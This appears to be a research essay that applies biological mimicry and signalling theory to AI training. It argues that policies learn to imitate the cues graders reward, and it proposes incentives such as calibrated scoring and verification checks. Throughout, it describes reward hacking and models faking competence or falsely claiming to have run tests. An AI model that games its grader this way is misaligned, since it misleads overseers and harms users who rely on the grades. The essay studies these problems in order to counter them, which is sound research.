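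Taylor and colleagues found that great tits that risked almost nothing learned to spot even very accurate mimics. They infer that a bird that avoids crude mimics in the wild may be able to tell them apart but lack the motivation. They also gave mantises, crab spiders and jumping spiders an unpleasant experience with each printed wasp. Mantises then treated an insect that was half fly and half wasp much like a full wasp, and crab spiders seemed to do the same. Jumping spiders did so only when the insect was 75% wasp. Mantises and spiders differ from birds in eyesight and hunting style as well as in what they risked, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of risk.

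An imitation can also be crude overall but accurate in the features that matter to the receiver. Taylor and colleagues trained 30 newly hatched chicks to expect a mealworm with a printed fly and nothing with a printed wasp. They then varied colour, size, pattern and shape separately. Chicks took longer to attack insects with more wasp-like colours, and size seems to have had some effect even though the insects differed by at most 2 mm. Pattern and shape mattered less. By analogy, a wrong answer may pass as correct if it has just the few features that the grader weighs.

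Another explanation for crude mimicry is that some mimics copy several originals at once. Gilbert (2005) reviewed the evidence on hoverflies and concluded that, of the recent theories, only Sherratt's version of this one fitted all the facts. Taylor and colleagues tested it by adding a second species of wasp at three of six feeding stations for birds. Insects intermediate between the two wasps were no better protected than equally accurate mimics of one wasp. But Sherratt expects intermediate mimics to do best when the originals live in different places or appear at different times, and these birds met both wasps together. A comparable case in grading would be a policy that has to score well with several graders whose preferences differ.

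### Receivers that never find out

Some receivers don't learn to recognise mimics because they avoid the experiences that would teach them. In *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, McLean and Herberstein (2021) filmed Australian ants, spiders and insects that mimic them, and non-mimicking arthropods as they walked, then trained a statistical classifier on their paths. When the training data included all three groups, the classifier recognised 74% of the mimics as prey but also mistook 47% of the ants for prey. When the data left out the mimics, as if a predator had never risked attacking a doubtful animal, those figures fell to 56% and 3%. A predator that never learns about mimics may therefore miss some prey but avoid attacking many ants.

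McLean and Herberstein also simulated predators that learn only from the animals they attack. These predators came to attack more than 70% of mimics when mimics made up a third of all potential prey, and 58% when mimics made up 5%. Rare mimics thus benefit partly because predators get too little practice in recognising them. Predators' haste may also protect crude mimics. Chittka and Osorio suggest that predators trade accuracy for speed, and that a mimic may escape while a predator decides.

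Crude mimicry might even make the system last longer. *Predator decision‐making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, by Sun and Ke, presents a mathematical model in which an intermediate degree of resemblance stabilises predator and prey populations and allows more mimics to live alongside the species they imitate.

Applied to grading, this research suggests that a grader who loses little by accepting a bad answer, or much by rejecting a good one, will keep rewarding crude imitation. Someone paid for each comparison may lose nothing by approving a wrong answer. A developer searching for rare correct solutions to hard problems may accept many wrong ones to avoid missing a correct one. Teaching such graders to spot imitations would change little unless their incentives changed too.

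A cue can also remain useful to the grader while harming the people who rely on the grades. Suppose *C*/*B* is 0.5 for the grader in the table but 10 for users, who live with the mistakes. The grader accepts 33% of the bad answers, but the best cut-off for users would accept only 3%. Per 1,000 answers, the grader gains about 500 points and the users lose about 740.

### The number of originals

The acceptance rule depends on the ratio of good answers to bad ones. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* challenges the corresponding idea about predators. Its simulated predator keeps a running estimate of the value of prey in warning colours. Each attack moves the estimate towards the value of the animal caught, and forgetting gradually moves it back up. The predator attacks such prey only when the estimate is at least as high as the value of other available food.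 After catching an original, it therefore leaves all similar prey alone for a while, and any mimics it meets during that time cannot raise the estimate.

In these simulations, the number of originals affected the risk of attack more than the ratio of originals to mimics did. When both became more common at a constant ratio, each original was safer. Changing only the number of mimics had less effect.

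Many experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations because they kept the total number of prey constant, so every added mimic replaced an original. The butterfly comparison between Ecuador and Costa Rica has a similar problem because the site with more mimics also had fewer originals.

This result probably doesn't apply to most graders. The simulated predator stops sampling after a bad experience, but a grader who trusts a cue keeps accepting answers that show it. If the grader discovers the mistakes, each bad answer adds to the evidence against the cue. The result would be more relevant if a few excellent answers impressed graders and most mistakes went unnoticed. Their trust might then depend more on the number of excellent answers than on the proportion of bad ones.

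### When AI helps experts more than novices

Economists have studied a similar problem in job applications and business pitches, which AI can now polish for anyone. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that this can make a pitch either less or more informative, depending on who benefits most from the help. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

$$s = a + e_n + G\,e_g + \epsilon$$

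Here *a* is the writer's effort, *e_n* the writer's expertise, *e_g* the boost the writer gets from AI, and ε random noise. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if not. The reader wants to know *e_n* but sees only *s*. Because the reader knows whether AI was available and how much it helps on average, they can discount a general rise in quality, but not the variation in how much AI helped each writer.

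The key quantity is the covariance between expertise and the boost, σ_ng, which is positive if experts tend to gain more and negative if novices do. The reader's average squared error is (1 − ρ²)σ_n², where σ_n² is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. With AI,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_{ng})^2}{\sigma_n^2\,(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_g^2 + 2\sigma_{ng} + \sigma_\epsilon^2)}$$

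where σ_g² and σ_ε² are the variances of the boost and the noise. Suppose that expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the average error is 0.5. With AI, it rises to 0.75 if the covariance is zero and 0.92 if the covariance is −0.5. It falls below 0.5 only if the covariance exceeds about 0.62, and reaches 0.33 at a covariance of 1. AI therefore makes the pitch less informative even when it favours neither group, and experts have to gain substantially more than novices before it helps the reader. In theory a strongly negative covariance could also help, because a poor pitch would become a sign of expertise, but Cowgill and colleagues consider this unlikely.

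They tested the model in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Some writers had worked in data science or management consulting, and others had run businesses in retail or education. Each wrote one pitch in their own field and one in the other, first unaided and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience of hiring or investing each read eight pitches, knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each pitch's writer had experience in the field.

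With ChatGPT, the average quality rating rose from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and the ratings varied less. Evaluators put the average chance that a writer was experienced at 45% both with and without ChatGPT, so they did not simply mistake polish for expertise. But with ChatGPT they had more trouble telling who was experienced, and they were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for further evidence, such as a background check.

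Cowgill and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 4–9%, based on the logarithms of evaluators' uncertainty and squared errors. The average squared error itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also low to begin with. The counts in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* imply that evaluators gave experienced writers a 47% chance of being experienced, on average, and inexperienced writers 43%. Half the pitches came from experienced writers, so an evaluator who always answered 50% would have had a lower squared error, 0.25.

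The differences between groups of writers are more informative about the theory. For writers from English-speaking countries, the estimated covariance was −0.034, which means ChatGPT helped novices more. For writers from other countries, it was +0.056. Cowgill and colleagues had suggested that people with limited English might need to know a field's vocabulary to use ChatGPT well. Both measures of accuracy improved for writers from other countries relative to the English-speaking group, but only one improved significantly. However, ChatGPT raised their quality ratings less, which contradicts the model's prediction that ratings rise more when the covariance is higher.

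Benzell and Fradkin raised some objections with Cowgill in a podcast episode also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. Fradkin doubted that anyone working for the study's pay of about $12 an hour was a real expert, and he saw the paper as a proof of concept whose numbers readers should not take literally. Cowgill replied that the theory requires only that some participants know more than others. He also suggested that AI so often helps novices more because many tests have a maximum score that good candidates already come close to, so only weaker candidates have much room to improve.

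The same reasoning can apply to grading, with training in place of ChatGPT. If training adds as much structure to wrong answers as to right ones, *d* stays the same, and a grader who raises the cut-off by the same amount is as accurate as before. A grader who keeps the old cut-off accepts more right and wrong answers. At *C*/*B* = 2, adding one unit of structure to every answer would then raise the share of wrong answers that are accepted from 13% to 44%. If training adds more structure to right answers than to wrong ones, the cue becomes more informative. This may be hard to achieve under a rubric that right answers already satisfy, because only wrong answers can still gain points. Researchers could check by measuring the cue before and after training, separately for right and wrong answers.

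## The case that honest signals last when faking costs more than it gains

A grader can tolerate some imitation, but would do better if weak senders had no reason to imitate. Economists and biologists have each worked out when weak senders have no such reason. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who learn how productive an applicant is only some time after hiring. Before hiring, they can see the applicant's education, which takes money, time and effort to get.

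In Spence's main example, education adds nothing to productivity. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting $y$ units of education costs less productive workers $y$ and more productive workers $y/2$. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least $y^*$ units is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and set wages accordingly. The extra pay is 1, so less productive workers will not get $y^*$ units if $y^*$ is above 1, and more productive workers will if it is below 2. If $y^*$ is between 1 and 2, the employers' experience with the people they hire confirms their belief. This depends on education costing less productive workers more, because if it cost both groups the same, both would respond to the wage offer in the same way.

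The same reasoning applies to a grader. Suppose acceptance is worth an effort of 10 to a sender, and each unit of some signal takes an effort of 2 from a skilled sender and 5 from an unskilled one. If the grader requires $s$ units, the skilled sender gains by complying when $2s < 10$ and the unskilled one when $5s < 10$. Only the skilled sender therefore gains when the grader requires between 2 and 5 units. If a tool cuts the effort to 0.5 per unit for everyone, both senders gain by meeting any requirement below 20, and no requirement separates them.

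| Required level | Skilled sender's net gain | Unskilled sender's net gain | Either sender's net gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +5 | +9.5 |
| 3 | +4 | −5 | +8.5 |
| 6 | −2 | −20 | +7 |
| 21 | −32 | −95 | −0.5 |

With the tool, both senders comply at any level below 20 and neither complies above it, so no required level, however high, lets the grader tell them apart.

The signal fails because the costs are now equal, not because they are low. If the tool had cut both costs tenfold, to 0.2 and 0.5, any level between 20 and 50 would still separate the two. But a grader may not be able to ask for that much. Spence makes a similar point about education available only in fixed amounts. If people could acquire only one unit or three, everyone would find one unit worth the cost and no one would find three worth it, even though the costs still differed.

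Spence also found that a signal can persist without being useful. Suppose employers pay the lowest wage to anyone without a certain qualification and an average wage to everyone with it. If the qualification is cheap enough, everyone acquires it to avoid the lowest wage, and employers learn nothing from it. This can happen even when the qualification costs everyone the same. A tidy layout could become a similar prerequisite if graders marked down every answer that lacked it.

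### The handicap principle

Darwin thought that peacocks had long tails because peahens preferred them, but he could not satisfactorily explain the preference. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that the tail tests a male's quality. Bright plumes attract predators and long ones make escape harder, so a male that has survived with them is probably of high quality. A peahen would do better with an equally good male without this burden, but she could not recognise him. Low-quality males cannot bluff, because they would be unlikely to survive the handicap. Zahavi presented the peacock and other cases as illustrations of this handicap principle, not as proof.

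Many biologists were sceptical of the idea until Grafen (1990) formulated it mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In Grafen's model, how much a male advertises can depend on his quality, and females infer his quality from his advertising. Advertising more lowers a male's fitness, but his fitness rises if females judge his quality to be higher.

Grafen then asks what must be true if neither side can gain by changing its behaviour and better males advertise more. Females must judge quality correctly, since otherwise they would do better with another rule. Advertising must harm the male that does it, because if it didn't, any male could gain by advertising slightly more and passing for a better one. It must also harm worse males more, or they would advertise as much as the better ones.

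In one of Grafen's examples, a male with a chance $q$ of surviving lowers it to $q^a$ by advertising at level $a$. Each further unit of advertising cuts the remaining chance by 20% for a male with $q = 0.8$, but by 80% for a male with $q = 0.2$. If these are the best and worst males, and the number of mates rises with the cube of perceived quality, Grafen's formula predicts that the best male will advertise until his chance of survival falls to 21%. The worst male advertises as little as possible and has a 20% chance, but the best male gets 64 times as many mates if he survives. If the worst male advertised as much as the best, his chance of surviving would be about one in 70,000. Grafen concluded that persuasive signals necessarily involve waste, since "only costs enforce honesty".

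### Why an honest sender need not pay

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals can be honest without this waste. In their simplest example, a sender can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every sender then signals its true quality at no cost, because the threat of death deters exaggeration. Milder penalties can also work if the cost rises steeply enough just above the honest level.

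A signal separates skilled from unskilled senders if it costs the unskilled sender more than acceptance is worth and the skilled sender less. In this example, acceptance is worth 10, and a signal at the required level of 3 costs the skilled sender 6 and the unskilled sender 15. The signal would separate them just as well if it cost the skilled sender nothing, or even benefited them. High costs do not guarantee honesty. If the signal cost both senders 8, both would send it and the grader would learn nothing.

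Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a more general proof. Suppose a sender of quality $q$ asks for an amount $z$ of some resource and gets a benefit $B(z)$ from it. The receiver wants to give only $\hat z$, which depends on $q$. The sender would prefer more, so honesty requires something that makes asking for more unprofitable. The paper calls this the trade-off function, $T$, and the sender's total payoff is $B + T$. Near the honest request, $T$ must have the form

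$$T = D(q) - B'(\hat z)\,(z-\hat z) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}B''(\hat z) + \varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

The second term cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more than $\hat z$. The third, with $\varepsilon$ greater than zero, makes the payoff lower on either side of $\hat z$. The first term, $D(q)$, is what the sender loses or gains by signalling honestly. It doesn't depend on the request, so it cannot affect which request is best. It can be negative, zero or positive, and when it is positive, honest signalling is itself profitable. When benefits and costs multiply, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or profitable.

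According to Számadó and colleagues, honest signals had to be costly in earlier models because those models assumed that stronger signals always cost more and that the worst senders bear no cost, so every sender above the worst must bear some cost. The proof by Számadó and colleagues describes honest equilibria but does not show that evolution will reach one, and partly dishonest equilibria may also exist.

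Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists misread Grafen's model as support for Zahavi's original idea, that waste makes a signal honest. They say the model instead supports a second idea, which Zahavi proposed in 1977, that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows. The males in Grafen's model advertise only as much as benefits them, and they do so despite the cost rather than because of it. Penn and Számadó add that signals can also be honest because high-quality senders gain more from a response, even if the signal's cost is the same for everyone.

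The peacock's train is the best-known example of a handicap, but it is weaker evidence for handicaps than it once seemed. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster. These results do not rule out other costs, such as attracting predators.

An experiment distinguished between the two explanations more directly. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which a computer randomly assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver decided whether to give the sender a prize. A sender who got the prize earned 1,200 forints, and a receiver earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

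In some rounds, both symbols cost the same. In others, one symbol cost every sender 1,500 forints more. In the rest, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more, and game theory predicts honesty only in these rounds. The researchers also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the more expensive symbol, got it free or received 100 for using it.

| | Choices of symbol that matched the sender's quality |
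|---|---|
| Both symbols cost the same | 49% |
| One symbol costs everyone 1,500 more | 56% |
| It costs low-quality senders 1,500 more, high-quality senders 200 more | 71% |
| High-quality senders pay 100 for the dearer symbol | 60% |
| They get it free | 57% |
| They receive 100 for using it | 59% |

The difference in costs between senders mattered much more than the honest sender's own cost, which had no significant effect. But even under the best conditions, signaling was far from fully honest. In the last rounds, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the symbol that would have identified them, and receivers made the right decision 58% of the time.

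### What remains of costly signalling

This criticism does not refute Spence's condition, because the condition concerns the difference in costs between senders. Spence did not claim that waste keeps a signal honest, and pointed out that raising $y^*$ raises productive workers' costs without sorting applicants any better.

Grafen's later paper, *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018), starts from traits that already increased with quality for other reasons, so receivers could use them as cues. It concludes that the same general theory can account for both handicaps and effectively free signals, depending on how the trait started out.

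Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, treat the costs of signaling as investments. A male's fitness depends roughly on his mating success multiplied by his survival, so he needs both. In the simplest case, each is proportional to the resources he spends on it, and an even split is best. A male with 4 units then spends 2 on display, and a male with 10 spends 5. The larger display reveals the male with more resources, and neither male wastes any. The paper also shows that honesty can break down if survival improves at an accelerating rate with investment, because the best males may then do better to spend less on display.

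Lachmann and colleagues expect costly signals where interests conflict and receivers cannot check whether a signal is true. A peahen learns about a male's genes only through her offspring, much too late to punish a cheat. Male sparrows, by contrast, advertise their fighting ability with a black bib that takes few resources to grow, and a rival that doubts the signal can test it by starting a fight.

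The source of a signal's cost also affects how long the signal lasts. If the cost comes from producing the signal, selection favours senders that can produce it with less effort or fewer resources, which can eventually undermine the signal. If receivers impose the cost, senders cannot reduce it this way, and receivers have little reason to. Training seems likely to reduce production costs too, because it favours whatever raises the score most easily.

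### What would keep a trained policy honest

Biologists and economists have described four things that can make cheating unprofitable: unequal costs, features that senders cannot fake, punishment of cheats, and shared interests. None of this work concerns AI training, so applying it to a policy is an inference. The main difference is that a policy's only cost of faking is what the grader or the training procedure deducts from its score. Writing more or sounding surer has almost no cost in itself. The developer pays for the extra computing, and that expense affects what the policy learns only if the developer includes it in the score.

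All four supports also require that the policy's signals can vary with the quality of its answers. Grafen says that animals know their own quality, consciously or not, to the extent that their advertising can depend on it. By this standard, a policy knows whether an answer is good if it can learn to write differently when the answer is likely to be right. If it can't, penalties for false confidence can only make it sound less confident about every answer.

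To make costs unequal, a developer would have to deduct more from wrong answers than from right ones for the same signal. A simple penalty on length deducts the same amount per word from both, just as the tool cut everyone's costs to 0.5. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not single out wrong answers either. These penalties may make answers shorter or plainer, but that alone would not make length or tone a better guide to whether an answer is right. Unequal benefits could also work, for example if the developer gave right answers a larger bonus for stating confidence.

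**Features that senders cannot fake** are reliable even without a penalty for faking. Biologists often call these indices, though Spence uses that word for anything an applicant cannot change, such as age. Lachmann and colleagues mention stripes that make an animal's size easier to judge. A small animal can grow the stripes, but they only make its small size more obvious. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, also argues that not all honest signals are costly.

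For a policy, the feature would have to come from something it does not control. A policy can write that it ran a program's tests whether or not it did, but it cannot easily fake a log that the developer's system records. Even a genuine log shows only that the program passed those tests, which may not cover what the user needs.

Punishment can keep even an easy-to-produce signal honest if receivers catch enough cheats. *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp* (Tibbetts and Dale, 2004) examined this in *Polistes dominulus*. Queens with more and wavier facial spots tend to be larger and to rank higher. The spots seem easy to produce, so it was unclear why weak wasps had not evolved the faces of strong ones. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, the researchers painted some wasps to alter their spots and painted others without changing the pattern.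 The wasps with altered spots met more aggression, while the others' fights were no worse than usual.

Scientific American's *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies* describes a later experiment in which Tibbetts also gave some wasps a hormone that made them more aggressive, then watched pairs of strangers fight for dominance. Wasps that looked strong but acted weak received more aggression than the others. Those that looked weak but acted strong received little aggression, though their rivals would not submit to them. Wasps altered to both look and act stronger had neither problem. The punishment therefore depends on a mismatch between face and behaviour, and a cheat that could fake both might escape it. A grader would similarly need evidence besides a model's claim of competence.

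Such evidence can be easy to get. A grader who cannot check how many zeros 1,000 factorial ends in could ask the policy to apply the same method to 25 factorial. If the policy counts one factor of 5 from each multiple of 5, it will get 5 zeros, but the grader can multiply the number out and see that there are 6.

The checks need not catch every false claim, but they must catch false claims more often than they wrongly flag true ones. Suppose a claim to have verified an answer gains 10 points if the grader accepts it and loses $F$ if the grader judges it false, while making no claim gains nothing. A policy that expects the grader to reject the claim with probability $d$ does better to leave it out when

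$$d > \frac{10}{10+F}$$

If graders catch 15% of false claims and wrongly reject 5% of true ones, the penalty must be above about 57 points to discourage false claims and below about 190 to keep true ones worth making. Lachmann and colleagues similarly argue that animals that punish dishonest signallers also punish honest ones they misread, so selection favours clearer signals.

People usually punish only lies that help the liar. A buyer will be angry with a car dealer who overstated a car's fuel economy, but probably not with one who understated it. Graders could likewise deduct more for false confidence than for needless doubt, though too large a difference might teach a model to express doubt about everything.

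**Shared interests** remove the reason to cheat. Grafen's model covers only persuasive signals, whose senders want a high assessment whether or not it is accurate. Worker honeybees that tell each other the hive's temperature may have no conflict of interest, and Grafen expects such signals to be clear and low-cost. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that honest, cost-free signals between relatives are possible under very general conditions, and that everyone does better with them than with the costly signals in earlier models. Economists have shown that cost-free messages can also be informative between unrelated people whose preferences are similar enough.

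When a policy trained on ordinary grades gives a wrong answer, it scores higher if the grader thinks the answer is right. Developers could remove this conflict of interest by rewarding the policy for making the grader's belief more accurate. For example, they could ask it for the probability that its answer is right and deduct the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy whose answer has a 60% chance of being right then loses the fewest points, on average, by saying 60%. This works only on questions where the developers can find out whether the answer is right. If the policy can tell those questions from the rest, it may learn to report its doubts on them and still sound certain elsewhere.

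## The case against comparing training with mimicry

The predictions so far assume that training acts on a policy much as natural selection acts on a mimic. This assumption is doubtful because the grader may never learn, one policy writes both the good and the bad answers, and training can change a policy in ways that selection cannot change an insect. Even where the comparison holds, Goodhart's law might explain the same facts more simply.

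### Graders that do not learn

Birds that keep finding harmless flies in wasp colours may start to attack them. Developers usually train a reward model first and then freeze it for the training run, so it gives numbered steps the same bonus however many wrong answers come to include them. Such training therefore lacks negative frequency dependence, the main check on mimics in the classical theory.

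This objection is correct for a single run, but theories of signalling also cover receivers that change slowly. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) examines how measures fail when people, animals or machines are rewarded or selected for them. In a commentary on the article, the biologist Keith Harris compares how fast receivers change their preferences, how fast senders strengthen a signal and how fast the signal becomes easier to produce. If receivers change much more slowly than senders, exaggerated signals can persist. A frozen reward model is the extreme case, since the way it scores outputs does not change at all.

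The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may then limit the imitation instead. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a feature by *e*^(*g*/β), where *g* is the feature's bonus and β is the size of the penalty. Suppose the layout earns 3 extra points, 20% of wrong answers have it at the start, and training cannot turn wrong answers into right ones. The layout then spreads to 40% of wrong answers if β is 3 and to 83% if β is 1. The number of right answers does not affect these figures, but it helps determine where imitation stops when graders learn.

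Receivers can still change between training runs. John and colleagues argue that a measure cannot diverge too far from its purpose if the people who use it are themselves under selection. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt. A developer whose users complain about bad answers likewise has a reason to replace the reward model. Imitation would then spread unchecked during each run, and the developer would act against it only afterwards.

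### One policy, two kinds of answer

Wasps and hoverflies are separate populations that can grow or shrink independently. A policy is a single system, which is a possible objection to describing wrong answers as spreading among right ones. However, a policy gives every possible answer a probability, and these probabilities can be treated as population shares. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this "population-policy equivalence" to Bloembergen and co-authors.

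*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the idea to analyse GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question. If *p* is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{good}} - f_{\text{bad}})$$

where η sets the speed of training and each *f* is an average score, measured relative to the other answers in the group. Bad answers become rarer as long as good ones score higher on average. The paper compares this to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread.

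The remaining difference, which affects the predictions, is that right and wrong answers to the same question compete directly, whereas a hoverfly does not take a wasp's place. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and the layout appears in 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Suppose a frozen grader rewards only the layout.

If all 1,000 answers are to one question, training moves probability from plain answers to laid-out ones, 86% of which are right. In the simplest model of selection, types of answer with equal scores keep their relative proportions. Rewarding layout, a superficial cue, therefore raises the share of right answers from 60% towards 86%, and layout stays as good a guide to correctness as before.

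Now suppose the answers are to 1,000 different questions, and the policy always gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Training can only change how the answers look, so accuracy stays at 60% while the chance that a laid-out answer is right falls from 86% to 60%. Mimicry should therefore be most severe on questions the policy cannot answer correctly. Researchers could test this by measuring the cue separately on those questions.

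Mattsson (2025) argues in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* that when a judge compares two answers to a mathematics question and both are accurate or both are wrong, the choice cannot reinforce accuracy, so it reinforces something else, such as brevity or an authoritative voice.

Mattsson also models training on human preferences as an evolutionary game between two populations of AI models, each of which can behave as people intend (aligned) or not (misaligned). Both populations become aligned unless the judge strongly favours one of them. In that case, the other becomes misaligned, because it gains more from the judge's occasional mistakes than from matching its favoured rival. The game is a precedent for applying evolutionary theory to graders, although it does not include cues of competence.

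### Random variation and directed change

Mutations arise without regard to what would help an organism, and selection keeps the few that do. Training calculates how to adjust each of a policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the score. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes a similar contrast using the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

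$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \text{average change between parent and offspring}$$

The first part is selection, the covariance between the trait *z* and relative fitness. In nature, when the trait is fitness itself, the second part is usually negative because most mutations are harmful. In AIs that design their own successors, the second part could instead reflect large, directed changes. The paper is about such AIs rather than ordinary training, but if training were directed in the same way, mimics could improve much faster than any insect.

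Training on grades is less directed than this suggests. The policy produces its answers partly at random, and the grader can reward only features that appear in them. Scores therefore still act on chance variation, though in the answers rather than in the weights.

The mathematical connection is close. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection among competing types, a type with share *w* and fitness *r* changes at the rate

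$$\dot w_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *r̄* is the average fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this equation to natural policy gradients, a training method that measures the size of each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the exact equation for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of options, with *r* as the score. Ordinary gradient ascent gives what it calls a "warped" version. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Bernasconi and co-authors with a formal treatment of the link in symmetric games.

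The difference between ordinary gradient ascent and the replicator equation matters most for rare features. If a feature has share *p* and a constant bonus, its share grows in proportion to *p*(1−*p*) under the replicator equation, but to *p*²(1−*p*)² under ordinary gradient ascent. Starting at 1% instead of 10% about doubles the time it takes to reach 50% under the replicator equation, and multiplies it by about eight under gradient ascent. A policy may therefore take a long time to copy a valuable cue simply because it seldom produced that cue at first.

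These derivations treat each option separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for many questions. If it learns to number its steps on questions it can answer, it may also do so on questions it can't, even if the grader has never rewarded a numbered wrong answer. Wasps cannot pass their stripes to flies in this way, so imitation may be easier in training than in nature.

A policy may also be able to predict what its grader will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested for this ability in models working on coding tasks. A model visibly hacked its reward only once direct tests found measurable signs of the ability. A policy that anticipates its grader could adopt a whole set of cues at once, and a theory of gradual selection would be poor at predicting when that happens.

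### Whether Goodhart's law is enough

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording, from Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under Campbell's law, a similar principle from the social sciences, indicators become corrupt when decisions depend on them. A well-known example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for their tails. Residents began to breed rats for the tails, and the rat population surged when the scheme ended.

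*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how AI models learn from rewards, applies Goodhart's law to reward hacking and concludes that optimization will eventually exploit any proxy. On this view, a response's layout stops indicating competence because training targets it, and the comparison with orchids that mimic wasps adds only new terms.

John and colleagues give a fuller account of what they call "proxy failure", in which a proxy diverges from the goal it stands for. They expect pressure towards failure when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and some ways of raising it do not serve the goal equally well. Other forces can resist this pressure, so failure need not follow.

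They also discuss four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, each of which has a counterpart in grading:

- **Regressional:** the highest-scoring answers owe part of their score to chance, so they are worse than they look.
- **Extremal:** training produces amounts of structure that the grader has never seen, where structure may no longer go with quality.
- **Causal:** adding structure to raise the score breaks the link between structure and quality.
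- **Adversarial:** whoever is being graded responds to the incentive in a way that breaks the link.

In a reply to commentaries on their paper, John and colleagues classify mimicry as "proxy exploitation", in which an outsider takes advantage of a signal between two other parties. They discuss it under open failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to its use as a target, and relying on it more may help. In closed failure, optimizing the proxy makes it worse, and relying on it more tends to do harm. Competence cues seem to belong under closed failure, since the grader's own scores lead the model to imitate them.

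Biologists themselves have used Goodhart's law. In *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, McCoy and Haig apply it to early pregnancy, when a mother's body rejects many embryos. In most mammals, a hormone from the mother helps maintain the pregnancy. The ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans evolved embryos that make their own version, which McCoy and Haig compare to a student forging an A+ on a report card. They think mothers came to require more of the hormone, so producing enough became a genuine test of an embryo's health. Embryos then evolved ways to pass this test without being healthier, such as making a longer-lasting hormone. The human embryo's version has a half-life of at least 11 hours, compared with under half an hour for the mother's.

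McCoy and Haig call this cycle the proxy treadmill. Receivers demand a stronger signal or add a new test, but they often keep using the old one. If only one peahen stopped preferring long tails, she might have short-tailed sons that other females reject. Princeton University faced a similar problem when it tried to curb high grades in 2004. Other universities did not follow, and Princeton dropped the policy in 2014.

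In *The Corruption of Honest Signals*, McCoy, Shultz and colleagues report signs of the same process in tanagers, which are brightly coloured birds. Males and females of a species have similar amounts and types of pigment, but only males have elaborate feather structures that amplify their colour. This evidence is suggestive, but in both cases the researchers had to infer the cycle's history from living animals and did not observe it happening.

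Goodhart's law and mimicry theory are therefore compatible. The law predicts that a cue will tend to become less reliable, but not by how much or for whom, or whether it can recover. In another of the commentaries, the biologist Peter Nonacs notes that warning signals rarely collapse even when many harmless species copy them, and he thinks the outcome depends largely on how much harm mistakes do and who suffers it.

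*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues that research on reward hacking lacks a theory of when and why models do it, and borrows hypotheses from criminology without claiming that machines are offenders. Mimicry theory can be useful in the same way if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Predictions that go beyond Goodhart's law

| Prediction from mimicry theory | Result that would count against it |
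|---|---|
| The more graders lose by accepting a bad answer, the sooner they stop rewarding a copied cue | Graders who learn of their mistakes stop at the same point whatever those mistakes cost |
| Imitation harms right answers that lack the cue, and later those that share it with fakes | Plain right answers score as well as laid-out ones while graders trust the layout, or laid-out right answers keep their scores after that trust is gone |
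| Graders trust the cue again once imitations become rare | Graders who still learn which answers were right go on ignoring it |
| Wrong answers acquire valid, cheap cues first | Weak or costly cues spread just as early, even though all the cues were equally common at the start |

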